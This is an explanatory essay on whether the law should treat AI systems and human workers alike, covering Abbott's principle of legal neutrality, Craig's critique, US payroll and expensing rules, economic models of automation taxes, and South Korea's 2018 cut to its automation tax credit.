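# Should the law treat AI systems and human workers alike?

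## What equal treatment of machines and workers means

Legal neutrality between AI and human workers is the idea that the law should, by default, treat a machine and a person alike when both do the same task. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey in England, proposed it as a general principle in 2020. Existing law departs from it in many places, which changes what an employer pays for choosing one or the other. Customer service is a useful example because software can already do much of the work.

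Suppose a shop employs a clerk to answer questions and issue refunds, and could buy a program to do the same work. In the United States, the shop and the clerk share a payroll tax on the clerk's wages, which funds social insurance. The shop must pay the minimum wage and overtime and keep the workplace safe, and it must not fire the clerk for joining a union. It must also pay for wrongs the clerk commits in the course of the work, under a doctrine called vicarious liability that courts developed around human employees.

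Other rules apply to the program but not to the clerk. One helps the buyer, because the shop can often deduct the whole cost of software in the year of purchase, which tax lawyers call expensing. Others put the program at a disadvantage. If a defective program harms a customer, its maker may face strict liability, meaning that the maker pays without proof of carelessness, whereas a person generally pays only for carelessness, or negligence. And if the program writes a help page with no human author, nobody owns the copyright. Abbott points out in the BRINK interview *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?* that a company does own the copyright in what its employees write for it.

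The number of employers that have already replaced workers with AI is uncertain. In July 2026 Uber laid off a tenth of its customer service team in favour of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). Most firms have not done this. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 service leaders and found that 21 percent had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7 percent on average (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). If the surveyed firms were of similar size, they cut about 3.5 percent of all their agents. Worldwide, call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Yet Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes overseas call centres as still growing fast. The two accounts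 are hard to reconcile, and headcounts alone cannot separate the effect of AI from that of moving jobs abroad.

### Abbott's principle and its limits

Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) argues, mainly on grounds of efficiency, that employers should choose between people and machines on merit, and that a rule burdening only one of them distorts the choice. A business may automate to save tax even though a person would do the job better, and a law may keep a driverless car off the road even though it is safer than a human driver. Abbott proposes that the law "should not discriminate between AI and human behavior", and applies this principle to tax, tort (the law of accidents and other civil wrongs), intellectual property and criminal law.

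The principle is a default that good reasons can override. Safety could justify sending a machine into a dangerous mine even if a person would mine more efficiently. There could be reasons not to leave life-and-death decisions to a machine, even if it is more efficient at identifying and destroying military targets. Abbott also says that neutrality should not come at the expense of transparency or accountability.

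The principle does not give machines rights. Abbott thinks AI does not morally deserve them because it lacks humanlike consciousness and interests. In his view, the law should treat AI as a holder of rights only where that would benefit people, much as it lets companies own property because this makes commerce easier. In criminal law, punishing an AI system might require recognising it as some kind of legal person. Abbott writes that such a status "could consist solely of obligations", but even that could encourage people to humanise AI and trust it too much.

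Abbott (2020) welcomes automation that improves efficiency and does not offer neutrality as a way to save jobs. In the book's closing chapter, *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality*, Abbott rejects protectionist limits on AI development. Neutral rules speed automation up where the law now holds machines back, and could slow it only where the law now subsidises them.

### Same rule, same cost, same standard

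"Not discriminating" between AI systems and human workers could mean that one rule covers both. It could also mean that the employer bears the same legal burden for both, so that they cost the same after taxes and damages, or that both face the same test of performance. These kinds of equality can conflict, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a clerk and a program each answer 10,000 refund questions a year. The clerk gets 200 wrong and the program 100, and each wrong answer costs a customer $50. Most of the clerk's mistakes come from complicated cases, so a careful clerk would have avoided only 50 of the 200. The program's mistakes are odd ones, and a careful clerk would have avoided all 100. Suppose also that a clerk normally makes 200 mistakes, while a good program makes only 20.

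| What the shop must pay for | Owed for the clerk | Owed for the program | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong answer | $10,000 | $5,000 | Rule and standard |
| Only answers a careful clerk would have got right | $2,500 | $5,000 | Rule and standard |
| Every wrong answer, at $25 for a clerk's and $50 for a program's | $5,000 | $5,000 | Cost and standard |
| Mistakes beyond the number normal for that kind of worker | $0 | $4,000 | Rule |

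The program makes half as many mistakes as the clerk in every row. A rule requiring payment for every wrong answer favours the program by $5,000, while the careful-clerk test favours the clerk by $2,500, although the wording and the test are the same for both. To make the burdens equal, the legislature has to set two prices and charge the program twice as much for each mistake.

Abbott's proposals use "neutral" in different senses. In tax, Abbott wants employers to bear the same cost whether they use a person or a machine. For accidents, Abbott wants the same standard of conduct to apply to both, and for inventions, one rule on what can receive a patent. A reform can therefore be neutral in one sense and favor one side in another, so it helps to know which sense is meant before accepting the label.

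A single standard need not be based on human performance, which is what Abbott means by saying that "sometimes people will need to be treated more like AI". Courts now judge conduct against that of a reasonable person because people usually do most things. Once machines usually do a task, and do it better, Abbott would have courts judge people against the machine, so a driver would be liable for a crash that a self-driving car would have avoided. In the interview with BRINK, Abbott extends the idea to surgery, saying that if a robot could remove a cancer twice as effectively as a surgeon, in half the time and with fewer complications, it would be "concerning" to let people go on competing for that work.

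In the refund example, what the shop owes depends on the standard. Suppose a good program would have correctly answered 180 of the 200 questions the clerk got wrong, and 80 of the 100 the shop's own program got wrong. Under a good-program test, the shop owes $9,000 for the clerk and $4,000 for the program. Under the careful-clerk test, it owed less for the clerk. The rule's wording is still the same for both, but it now gives the shop a reason to replace the clerk, and that reason gets stronger whenever programs improve.

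### What automation does to jobs

Whether a push towards automation hurts workers as a group depends on how much the machine saves. Economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, separate two effects, as MIT Sloan explains. Under the displacement effect, demand for workers falls when machines take over their tasks. Under the productivity effect, demand for workers rises when automation cuts costs and output grows, because the remaining tasks still need people.

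Suppose a company's 100 clerks each earn $40,000 and together answer a million questions a year, at $4 a question. A program takes over half the questions, and 50 clerks lose their jobs regardless of what the program costs. If it costs 40 cents a question, the company saves $1.8 million a year, which would pay for 45 jobs if spent entirely on other people's work at the same wage. If it costs $3.80 a question, the company saves $100,000, enough for two and a half jobs. Forty-five is a generous figure, since some of the savings will go on things that need little labour, but it leaves out anyone the software maker hires. The new jobs may also suit other people in other places.

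Acemoglu and Restrepo call the $3.80 kind "so-so" technology, meaning automation that displaces workers while barely lowering costs. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives the examples of self-checkout and the automated menus that airlines put between callers and staff. According to Bloomberg Law's *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), Acemoglu fears a future full of such tools more than one in which AI takes everyone's job, because AI that powerful would at least raise productivity enormously.

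Unequal legal rules can make so-so automation profitable when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a program costs $4.10 a question and a clerk costs $4.00. No company would buy the program. But if taxes and other legal charges add 30 cents to each question a clerk answers and nothing to the program's, a company saves 20 cents a question by switching, even though the work now uses ten cents more in resources. Fifty clerks lose their jobs, with no productivity gain to offset the loss. Equal charges would prevent this switch and would leave the 40-cent program just as attractive.

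The law can also block good programs. If liability rules added $4 to the cost of each answer from the 40-cent program, it would cost more than a clerk even with the 30 cents of charges, and the company would keep its clerks. Under neutral rules, the company would adopt the program and 50 clerks would lose their jobs. Neutrality should therefore improve the average quality of automation, but it would reduce the amount only if the law now subsidises bad programs more than it blocks good ones.

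### Pace and direction

Pace is how fast machines take over tasks from people. Suppose that 20 of the company's 100 clerks leave voluntarily each year. If the program takes over ten clerks' work a year for five years, the company need not dismiss anyone and still hires ten people a year. If the program takes over 50 clerks' work in a single year, the company dismisses 30 people. Either way, half the work ends up automated. A rule that only delays automation can therefore do some good, though it also delays the savings.

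The direction of a new technology is whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides an untrained person through every repair, so airlines have no reason to keep paying for a mechanic's skill. The second suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder faults, though experienced mechanics may face new competition from beginners. The third trains mechanics to service spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet. In their scheme, only tools like the third, which create new tasks for people, are unambiguously good for workers. Such tasks add up over time, and in 2018 more than six in ten American workers were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

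Neutral rules have only a weak effect on which kinds of technology get built. They remove a legal reason to prefer tools that replace workers, but Acemoglu and colleagues argue that leading firms also expect higher profits from automating expertise than from extending it, and that the AI field is attached to the goal of machines that outdo people at everything. A level tax code, one of nine policy directions they consider, would change neither. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans shares the wish for technology that spreads its gains more equally, but he finds that their paper never clearly defines "pro-worker" AI and doubts that it is clear enough to serve as a goal. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that most real technologies mix several of their categories, which makes it hard to write a law that rewards the right ones. Neutral rules at least do not require officials to sort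 good tools from bad.

### Craig's objection

Carys Craig, a law professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, thinks neutrality is the wrong place to start. In *The Relational Robot* (2022), a review essay on Abbott's book, Craig calls it a potentially dangerous default. The case for neutrality rests on the analogy that the clerk and the program give similar answers, so the law should treat them similarly. Craig considers this a false equivalence because it compares the two as separate producers of output and overlooks the relationships between people that legal rules exist to shape.

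The payroll tax, for example, penalizes hiring people when seen as a cost, but it also ties a worker to an employer and to a social insurance system that will pay the worker a pension, which a program will never need. The rule against firing a clerk for joining a union has no counterpart for software. Craig would keep the word "neutrality" but use it to mean that lawmakers should first decide what a rule is for, and then treat people and machines in whatever way serves that purpose consistently, even if the treatment differs.

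Abbott answered Craig and other commentators in *Rational Robots* (2022), but the limits set out in Abbott's earlier book already provide much of a reply. The book says that AI "can behave like a person, but it is not like a person", and that the differences will sometimes call for different rules. Equal treatment applies to conduct in a shared task, so it does not entitle a program to a pension or a union. Abbott also takes the law's purposes into account, arguing that neutral treatment helps the law achieve its underlying goals.

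That brings the two closer than Craig's language suggests, but they still disagree about who has to justify what. Under Abbott's default, anyone who wants a special rule for machines or for people must give a reason, while Craig asks for a reason behind every rule, including equal ones. Abbott's default is easier to apply, and it is strongest where the law came to treat machines and people differently by accident, as Abbott thinks happened in tax. It is much less useful in employment law, where most rules protect people from things that cannot happen to a program, so there would nearly always be a good reason to depart from it.

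## What US tax law takes from a wage and from a machine

Tax law came to favour machines only partly by accident, though Abbott thinks it was an accident. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) acknowledge that lawmakers tax capital lightly on purpose, out of a long-standing belief that taxing wages does less harm to the economy. They think nobody meant that policy to decide whether a person or a robot does a job, but tax benefits that come only with the robot can still lead an employer to choose it.

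### What a firm saves by replacing a worker

Abbott and Bogenschneider count three such benefits. The simplest is that nobody pays payroll tax on a machine. The employer and the employee each pay 7.65 percent of a worker's wage, made up of 6.2 percent for Social Security, the public pension system, and 1.45 percent for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The Social Security part applies only up to a yearly ceiling on earnings.

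The second benefit is timing. A business pays tax on its profit, so every cost it deducts lowers its tax bill. It normally deducts the price of a machine over several years (depreciation), and the law often lets it do so faster than the machine loses value. Abbott and Bogenschneider compare a $100,000 robot that lasts seven years with a worker who earns $100,000 over the same seven years. The firm might deduct $50,000 for the robot in the first year, $30,000 in the second and $10,000 in the third. After three years it has deducted $90,000 for the robot and about $43,000 for the worker. The totals end up the same, but the tax savings on the robot arrive sooner. Large firms may also like that deducting faster for tax than in their published accounts can raise reported earnings.

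A third difference comes from consumption taxes. Many US states exempt business machinery from sales tax, while workers pay that tax when they shop. Abbott and Bogenschneider argue that employers have to raise pay to make up for it. This effect is hard to measure because it depends on how much wages rise.

When a machine takes over a job, the government loses the taxes on the wage. Individual income taxes and employment taxes made up 85 percent of the Internal Revenue Service's net collections in 2015, and business income taxes less than 12 percent. Abbott and Bogenschneider take a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate work paying $2.7 trillion a year in the US and apply tax rates of 25 to 55 percent. They conclude that governments could lose hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or even trillions. Multiplying the figures gives $675 billion to $1.5 trillion, but the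 loss would be that large only if displaced workers earned nothing afterwards and nobody paid tax on the money firms saved.

The technology policy institute ITIF rejects the first assumption. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), it argues that the tax base would shrink only if labour's share of income fell dramatically for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers find other work. A projection by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab falls between the two positions. According to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), they expect rapid AI growth to raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, rather than income shifting from wages to profits.

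### A $100,000 salary and a $100,000 machine

Suppose a company pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent and can get a job done by either a person on a $100,000 salary or a machine that costs $100,000. Suppose having money a year earlier is worth 7 percent to the company. The table compares the salary with the machine when its cost is expensed and when it is written off in five equal yearly parts, starting in the year of purchase.

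| | Salary | Machine, expensed | Machine, five-year write-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | $0 | $0 |
| Corporate tax saved, in today's money | $22,610 | $21,000 | $18,430 |
| Cost after tax | $85,040 | $79,000 | $81,570 |

The expensed machine costs $6,040 less than the worker, entirely because of the payroll tax. Without that tax, the salary and the expensed machine would each cost $79,000. Under the five-year write-off, the machine would cost $2,570 more than it does with expensing, but still $3,470 less than the worker. So expensing causes a little over two-fifths of the machine's advantage if the five-year write-off is the normal treatment, and none of it if the normal treatment is the immediate deduction that wages get.

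Expensing changes only when the company deducts the cost, so the value of expensing depends on interest rates. At an annual rate of 2 percent instead of 7, it would save the company about $810.

### Are wages expensed too?

Defenders of expensing use the tax treatment of wages as their benchmark. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a company deducts wages in full in the year it pays them, and argues that treating equipment the same way is equal treatment, not a subsidy. Watson makes the same argument in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours lower taxes on investment.

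When a company deducts the full price of a machine immediately, the government in effect pays 21 percent of the price and later takes 21 percent of what the machine earns. It does the same with a wage. In both cases the company pays 79 percent of the cost and keeps 79 percent of the earnings, so its rate of return is the same as without the tax. The corporate tax therefore gives it no reason to prefer one to the other.

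The left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy takes the opposite view. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026) compares a $500,000 machine, which a firm deducts at once, with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years, whose pay the firm deducts over ten years. But the machine costs more in today's money, because ten yearly payments of $50,000 starting today are worth only about $376,000 at a 7 percent discount rate. The firm also deducts the machine's cost sooner because it pays for the machine sooner.

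Wamhoff and colleagues add that the firm may buy the machine with a loan and repay it over the ten years. It then gets the deduction well before it makes the payments. The lender charges interest, but the firm still comes out ahead because it can usually deduct that interest too. On a $500,000 loan at 7 percent, repaid in ten equal yearly parts, the interest deductions are worth about $31,000 in today's money. Expensing alone is therefore neutral between machine and wage, but combining it with borrowing subsidises the machine. Wamhoff and colleagues also want to limit interest deductions, and note that even many supporters of expensing see the combination as a possible tax shelter.

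They also propose a different neutral rule, under which firms would deduct a machine's cost only as it wears out. Both proposals apply one rule to machines and people, since firms would deduct every cost either when they pay it or when they use it up. The two rules give the same result for a wage, because the firm pays for the work and uses it in the same year. They give different results for a machine that lasts for years, and the principle of equal treatment is not enough to choose between them.

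The case for expensing depends on whether the tax should fall on what Watson calls the normal return, a return just large enough to make an investment worthwhile. Expensing exempts that return, so the tax falls only on profits above it. Michel regards a tax on the normal return as a second tax on wages that someone saved. Wamhoff and colleagues are more concerned that people who live off wealth pay less tax than people who live off work.

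Michel concedes that the payroll tax is the only significant difference remaining in a firm's choice between a worker and a machine, but argues that workers bear it through lower pay. If they bear all of it, the company in the example offers a salary of $92,890 and pays $7,110 in payroll tax, for a total of $100,000, and the gap disappears. However, an employer cannot cut the pay of someone already on the minimum wage, and some workers would take another job or stop working rather than accept a cut. The real gap is between nothing and $6,040, and it is probably widest for low-paid work.

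### AI bought as a service

A company that replaces clerks with AI may pay a provider by the month, or by the amount of text the model handles, instead of buying a machine. It can deduct the bill in the same year as an ordinary expense. A $100,000 subscription costs $79,000 after tax whether or not the law allows expensing of machines, so its tax advantage over the $100,000 salary comes entirely from the payroll tax.

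Expensing helps the data centre's owner, who can deduct the servers at once but must write off the building, like most buildings other than factories, over decades. The AI provider's customers gain only as far as competition forces it to pass the saving on. Repealing expensing would therefore slightly raise the price of AI for the clerk's employer and leave the payroll tax on the clerk unchanged. Wamhoff and colleagues mention a narrower bill from Senator Warner that would make the fastest write-offs for data centres depend on their energy efficiency and environmental design.

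### Five remedies

Abbott and Bogenschneider list five ways to make the tax code neutral between workers and machines, which lawmakers could combine. One is to withdraw deductions from firms whose level of automation passes a threshold. The size of the cut matters a great deal, because if the company in the example lost the whole deduction, the machine would cost $100,000 after tax against $85,040 for the worker. The Treasury would also have to measure how automated a firm is.

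Another proposal is an automation tax on layoffs, modelled on unemployment insurance, for which US employers pay more if they lay off more people. Firms might rush to dismiss workers before the tax began, so Abbott and Bogenschneider would backdate it. Wamhoff and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that a new company that used machines from the start would never lay anyone off and so would pay nothing.

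Abbott and Bogenschneider propose a "corporate self-employment tax" on firms with high profits relative to their wage bill. It would replace the payroll taxes that human workers would have brought in. The technology writer William Meisel had proposed a similar tax based on sales per employee, but Abbott and Bogenschneider prefer to use profits because a discount retailer can have enormous sales and thin margins.

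Raising the corporate tax rate would shift more of the tax burden to capital, but it would make every deduction worth more. At 35 percent, the rate until 2017, expensing would save the company in the example $4,290 instead of $2,570. Abbott and Bogenschneider therefore recommend a higher rate only together with other changes.

The remaining option is to give human workers matching tax breaks, above all by repealing the employer's share of the payroll tax. That would close the whole gap in the example without requiring a definition of a robot. It would also deplete Social Security's funds faster, and Congress would need to replace the lost revenue. Payroll and self-employment contributions supply about 35 percent of federal tax collections.

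### How taxes move the line between people and machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate how much automation the tax code causes. Their model ranks the economy's tasks by how much better people are at them than machines. Firms give each task to whichever costs less after tax, so machines do the tasks up to a cut-off and people do the rest. A tax on wages or a tax break for machines raises the cut-off, so machines take on more of the work that suits people.

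At the cut-off, a machine and a person cost the firm almost the same, so automating one more task saves almost nothing, which is what "so-so" automation means. Suppose a worker costs $100 and a machine $99. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that tax takes 25.5 percent of what the firm pays for the worker. They also assume that the worker's time is worth about 15 percent less elsewhere than in the job, because people who lose a job typically suffer a lasting fall in earnings of 5 to 25 percent. On these figures, the worker's time is worth about $63. If the worker ends up out of work, the firm saves $1, but the economy spends $99 on a machine to free time worth $63.

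### Measuring the two tax rates

The 25.5 percent comes from a formula for the share of a firm's spending on a worker that the worker does not receive:

effective labour tax = [salary × (income tax rate + payroll tax rate) + benefits × (1 − 0.65)] ÷ (salary + benefits)

The payroll tax rate is 15.3 percent, counting both the employer's and the worker's halves, and the income tax rate is about 10 percent, the average for people below the top 5 percent of earners. Benefits such as health insurance are tax-free, but Acemoglu and colleagues draw on research that suggests workers value a dollar of benefits at only 65 cents, and they count the other 35 cents as a tax. A worker with a $90,000 salary and $10,000 of benefits would face $22,770 in taxes and $3,500 in lost value, or 26.3 percent of the total. Using national data on pay, Acemoglu and colleagues get 25.5 percent. Their upper estimate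 of 33.5 percent adds the public support that people lose when they take a job, worth about 8 percent of average pay.

The effective tax on capital is the share of an investment's required return that goes to tax. If a machine must earn 5 percent a year for investors to receive 4.5 percent, the effective tax is 10 percent. The calculation includes corporate tax, taxes on dividends and interest, and the value of depreciation deductions. By this measure, the tax on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous depreciation explains about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

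Michel doubts that capital is taxed so lightly, and cites estimates that put the average tax on investment mostly at about 25 to 35 percent, compared with a federal average of 17 percent on labour. But average rates include tax on very profitable investments. Whether to buy one more machine depends on the marginal rate, which applies to an investment that only just covers its costs. So-so automation earns no extra profit to tax, so the marginal rate is the one that matters for it. The owner of an excellent program that saves a lot of money does pay corporate tax on the gain.

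### The best rates, and a tax on small savings

Acemoglu and colleagues then ask which rates would raise the same revenue with the least harm. Their answer depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to a tax by working less or saving less. Their formulas can be written as:

capital: t ÷ (1 − t) = m ÷ 0.65

labour: t ÷ (1 − t) = m ÷ 0.7 − 0.15 × (1 − m)

Here t is the tax rate, 0.65 and 0.7 are the elasticities of capital and labour, and m, which rises with the government's need for money, is about 0.236. The last term lowers the labour tax because too few people are already in work when wages exceed the value of workers' time. The resulting tax rates are 26.65 percent for capital and 18.22 percent for labour.

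The best system in their model therefore taxes capital and labour at different rates. Equal rates would be best if, for instance, the two elasticities were the same and the labour market worked perfectly. The exact rates are also uncertain. The conference draft, which Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020) summarises, put the ideal rates at 22 percent for capital and 9 percent for labour.

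Congress may be unable to reach the ideal rates, for instance because it needs the revenue from payroll taxes. For that case, "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" proposes an automation tax on machines in tasks where people still have the advantage. With other taxes unchanged, the best rate is 10.15 percent, so a firm would automate a task only if doing so cut the cost by more than that. The tax would keep a firm from replacing the clerk who answers questions at $4.00 each with a program that costs more than about $3.59 per question. It would stop a program that costs $3.80 but not one that costs 40 cents.

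| Policy | Labour tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Change in employment | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s system | 25.5% | 10% | none | – | – |
| Best rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | +4.02% | +0.44% |
| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | −0.10% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +0.16% |

Output barely falls under the automation tax because the machines it stops were saving so little. The policy in the last row cuts the capital tax, even though it was already too low, because machines make the remaining human work more valuable when they do tasks they already do well. The best policy in the model therefore has more machines in those tasks and fewer at the cut-off, where they save little.

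In the model, cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by about 1 percent, at a cost of $162,851 in lost revenue per job. A labour tax cut with the same total cost would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job, partly because it would have reduced automation instead of encouraging it.

Moving to the best tax rates would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent. This would be a one-time reduction, and better machines could still expand the range afterwards. Fair taxes may also not be enough to change the direction of technology. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues show that if past policy has drawn too much research into automation, the government may also need to subsidise the creation of new tasks for people.

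### Katz's and Zwick's objections

In one of two comments the journal printed with the paper, Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, doubts that a tax authority could ever run the automation tax. It can tell software from buildings, but it cannot see which tasks a piece of software takes over, and some software makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Firms would also relabel their equipment to escape the tax. Katz prefers subsidies for the workers most at risk.

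Katz also worries about foreign competition. A machine that saves a firm 5 percent may look so-so, yet keep the firm in business against rivals abroad. Katz cites French research in which automation increased employment in industries that compete internationally, but not in others. A tax on automation that brings small savings could therefore reduce employment in the industries where those savings matter most.

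Eric Zwick, a tax economist at the University of Chicago, agrees that firms would find ways around the tax, and points to consultants who already help companies reclassify parts of new buildings as equipment that they can write off faster. In the discussion, Acemoglu accepted that the tax's practicality needed rethinking, and said that lower payroll taxes and smaller subsidies to capital would do good even without the tax. That is close to Abbott's position, since the government would correct the rates and let firms choose between workers and machines.

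Zwick mainly objects to the elasticity of 0.65 used for how strongly savers respond to taxes on capital. The more strongly they respond, the more harm those taxes do and the lower the best rate. The 0.65 comes from studies of wealth taxes, mainly in small European economies, whereas a well-known study of an earlier US investment tax break found values from 6 to 14. With their other assumptions unchanged, the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues still imply that labour is overtaxed relative to capital at any elasticity up to about 2.8 if capital is taxed at 10 percent, and up to nearly 6 if it is taxed at 5 percent. Katz's suggestion that the true value may exceed one would therefore shrink their result without reversing it, but a value in Zwick's range would reverse it.

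The higher estimates are probably too high for this purpose. They come from a temporary tax break, which gives firms a reason to hurry purchases they would have made anyway, and Acemoglu replied that the economy-wide supply of savings responds less than individual firms do. The direction of the finding looks fairly reliable, but its size does not. Zwick notes that depreciation breaks only let firms take deductions sooner, so they should matter little when interest rates are low, and that studies of past breaks have mostly found employment unchanged or higher.

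### Expensing since 2025

When Acemoglu and colleagues wrote, full expensing was temporary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the share of the cost that companies could expense fell from 100 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025 and was due to reach zero by 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently restored full expensing and extended expensing to factory buildings. It also let companies expense research again, including software they develop themselves. Since 2022, they had had to write off these costs over five years.

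The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the effective tax rate on corporate equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and on ready-made software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. These estimates count taxes over the whole life of an investment, and they are as low as those of Acemoglu and colleagues. That bears on Michel and Zwick's suspicion that Acemoglu and colleagues got such low rates by counting early deductions and missing the tax that firms pay later.

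The rate on software is now 7.8 percent when a corporation pays for it with shareholders' money and minus 23.3 percent, a subsidy, when it pays with borrowed money. The rate on research is minus 47.2 percent with the usual mix of financing, because research gets a tax credit as well as expensing. This treatment of research may be the tax code's biggest help to companies that buy AI as a service, since it lowers the cost of developing the models they rent.

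Even so, the law is likely to have only a small effect on the pace of automation. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the cost of using business capital by 2.3 percent and will raise investment by about 1.4 percent. Large changes in the tax rate have small effects on cost because the rate applies only to the return on a machine, and most of the yearly cost of software is its loss of value. If $100,000 of software loses $25,000 of its value in a year and investors want $4,000 after tax, the fall in the tax rate from 20.2 to 1.8 percent saves about $940, or 3 percent of the yearly cost. The employer's payroll tax, by contrast, adds 7.65 percent to the whole wage.

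## South Korea's cut in its tax credit for automation

In 2018, South Korea cut its tax credit for automation equipment for medium-sized and large firms but kept the full credit for small ones. This let economists compare the two groups before and after the change. Governments rarely change the tax on machines for only some firms, so most estimates of how taxes affect automation come from models. Newspapers called the change a "robot tax", but Korea still subsidised robots for all firms, though less generously for the larger ones.

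### What the reform changed

South Korea introduced its tax credit for automation in 2002. It covers industrial robots, automated production lines and warehouses, and some computers and software, such as programs for managing orders and deliveries. When a firm buys the equipment, it subtracts a percentage of the purchase price from its tax bill, and it still deducts depreciation in the usual way. A credit is worth more than a deduction of the same size because a deduction only reduces taxable profit. The rates below come from Braun's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, whose first chapter evaluates the reform.

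| Firm size | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

South Korea cut its tax credit for automation by two percentage points for medium and large firms and left it at 7 percent for small firms. ITIF reports that the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent, but 7 percent was the rate for small firms.

To count as small, a firm must be independent and have total assets below 500 billion won (about $450 million) and sales below a ceiling that varies by industry. A 50-worker factory that belongs to a big business group therefore lost part of its credit, while an independent factory of the same size kept its full credit.

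The loss was modest. A medium-sized firm's credit on a $100,000 machine fell from $5,000 to $3,000. Braun calculates that the total value of the tax savings on such a machine fell from $24,459 to $22,459, assuming a 24 percent corporate tax, ten years of depreciation and a 5 percent discount rate. The machine's cost after tax therefore rose by about 2.6 percent.

The government that took office in May 2017, after the president's impeachment, wanted to reduce inequality and tax breaks for big companies, so the cut had little to do with robots. The government did not choose firms according to how much they were automating, which helps the comparison. But it also cut research credits for large firms and the credit for safety equipment, and those changes affected many of the same companies, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the automation credit.

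### The fall in robot installations

Braun wrote the chapter with four other economists, and they also published it as a discussion paper, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*. They knew how many robots each industry installed each year but not which firms bought them, so they began with industries. One test compares each Korean industry with the same industry in Japan, which has a similar income per person and also uses many robots. Installations in the two countries moved in parallel before 2018 and then diverged. From 2018 to 2021, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year than the comparison with Japan implies. The dissertation's introduction gives 28 percent, the figure usually quoted. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error consistent with a fall of anywhere from 3 to 50 percent.

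Another test compares industries within Korea where many firms lost part of the credit with industries where few did. Installations in the most exposed industries fell by about 76 percent relative to the least exposed, again with a wide margin of error.

These are big responses to a 2.6 percent rise in cost, which should stop only purchases that were barely worthwhile. Taken at face value, the comparison with Japan means that over a quarter of the robots Korean firms would have bought were barely worthwhile, which would be so-so automation on a large scale. Braun points out that studies of other investment tax breaks have found responses of similar size. In one, ending a 40 percent first-year write-off, worth slightly less than a two-point tax credit, cut investment by 17 to 20 percent.

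The cut in the credit was probably not the only cause of the decline. Braun dates the start of the decline to 2017, when firms could still claim the old rates and had a reason to hurry their purchases. Electronics and car makers also buy a large share of the robots, so a few companies finishing a round of factory building could lower the national figure.

### What happened to jobs

To study employment, Holtmann and colleagues used company accounts from 2014 to 2021. They matched firms that lost part of the credit with unaffected firms of similar size, age, industry and past investment, then compared how the two groups changed. They dropped the most profitable companies, whose corporate tax rate also rose in 2018. Half the remaining observations are of firms with 70 employees or fewer, so the results describe ordinary manufacturers and exclude the largest companies, which account for many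 of the robots.

Holtmann and colleagues write in their abstract that affected firms increased employment. The average increase was 2 percent, which is not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from a 1 percent fall to a 5 percent rise.

The results change when the firms are split by how easily they can raise money, using an index that treats older and larger firms as having easier access to finance.

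| Effect of losing two points of credit | All firms | Firms with easier finance | Firms short of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of total assets | −2.8 points* | +0.3 points | −5.5 points* |
| Number of employees | +2% | +4%* | +2% |
| Sales | +1% | +6%* | +1% |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Firms with easier access to finance kept investing as much as before and hired about 4 percent more people. Their wage bill hardly rose, so Braun infers that most of the new workers were low-paid. Firms short of cash cut investment sharply and did not hire significantly more. Kang, Lee and Quach, whose 2024 working paper Braun summarises, found a similar job gain using a different method, comparing firms on either side of the revenue thresholds. They estimated that employment rose by 3.8 percent at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per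 worker fell.

The job gain among firms with easier finance is therefore fairly credible. The contrast with cash-poor firms is less certain, because the gap between 4 and 2 percent is small enough to be chance and the index is based only on a firm's own size and age. Since many firms lost the credit because they belonged to a business group, some of those labelled short of cash may be young subsidiaries of rich companies.

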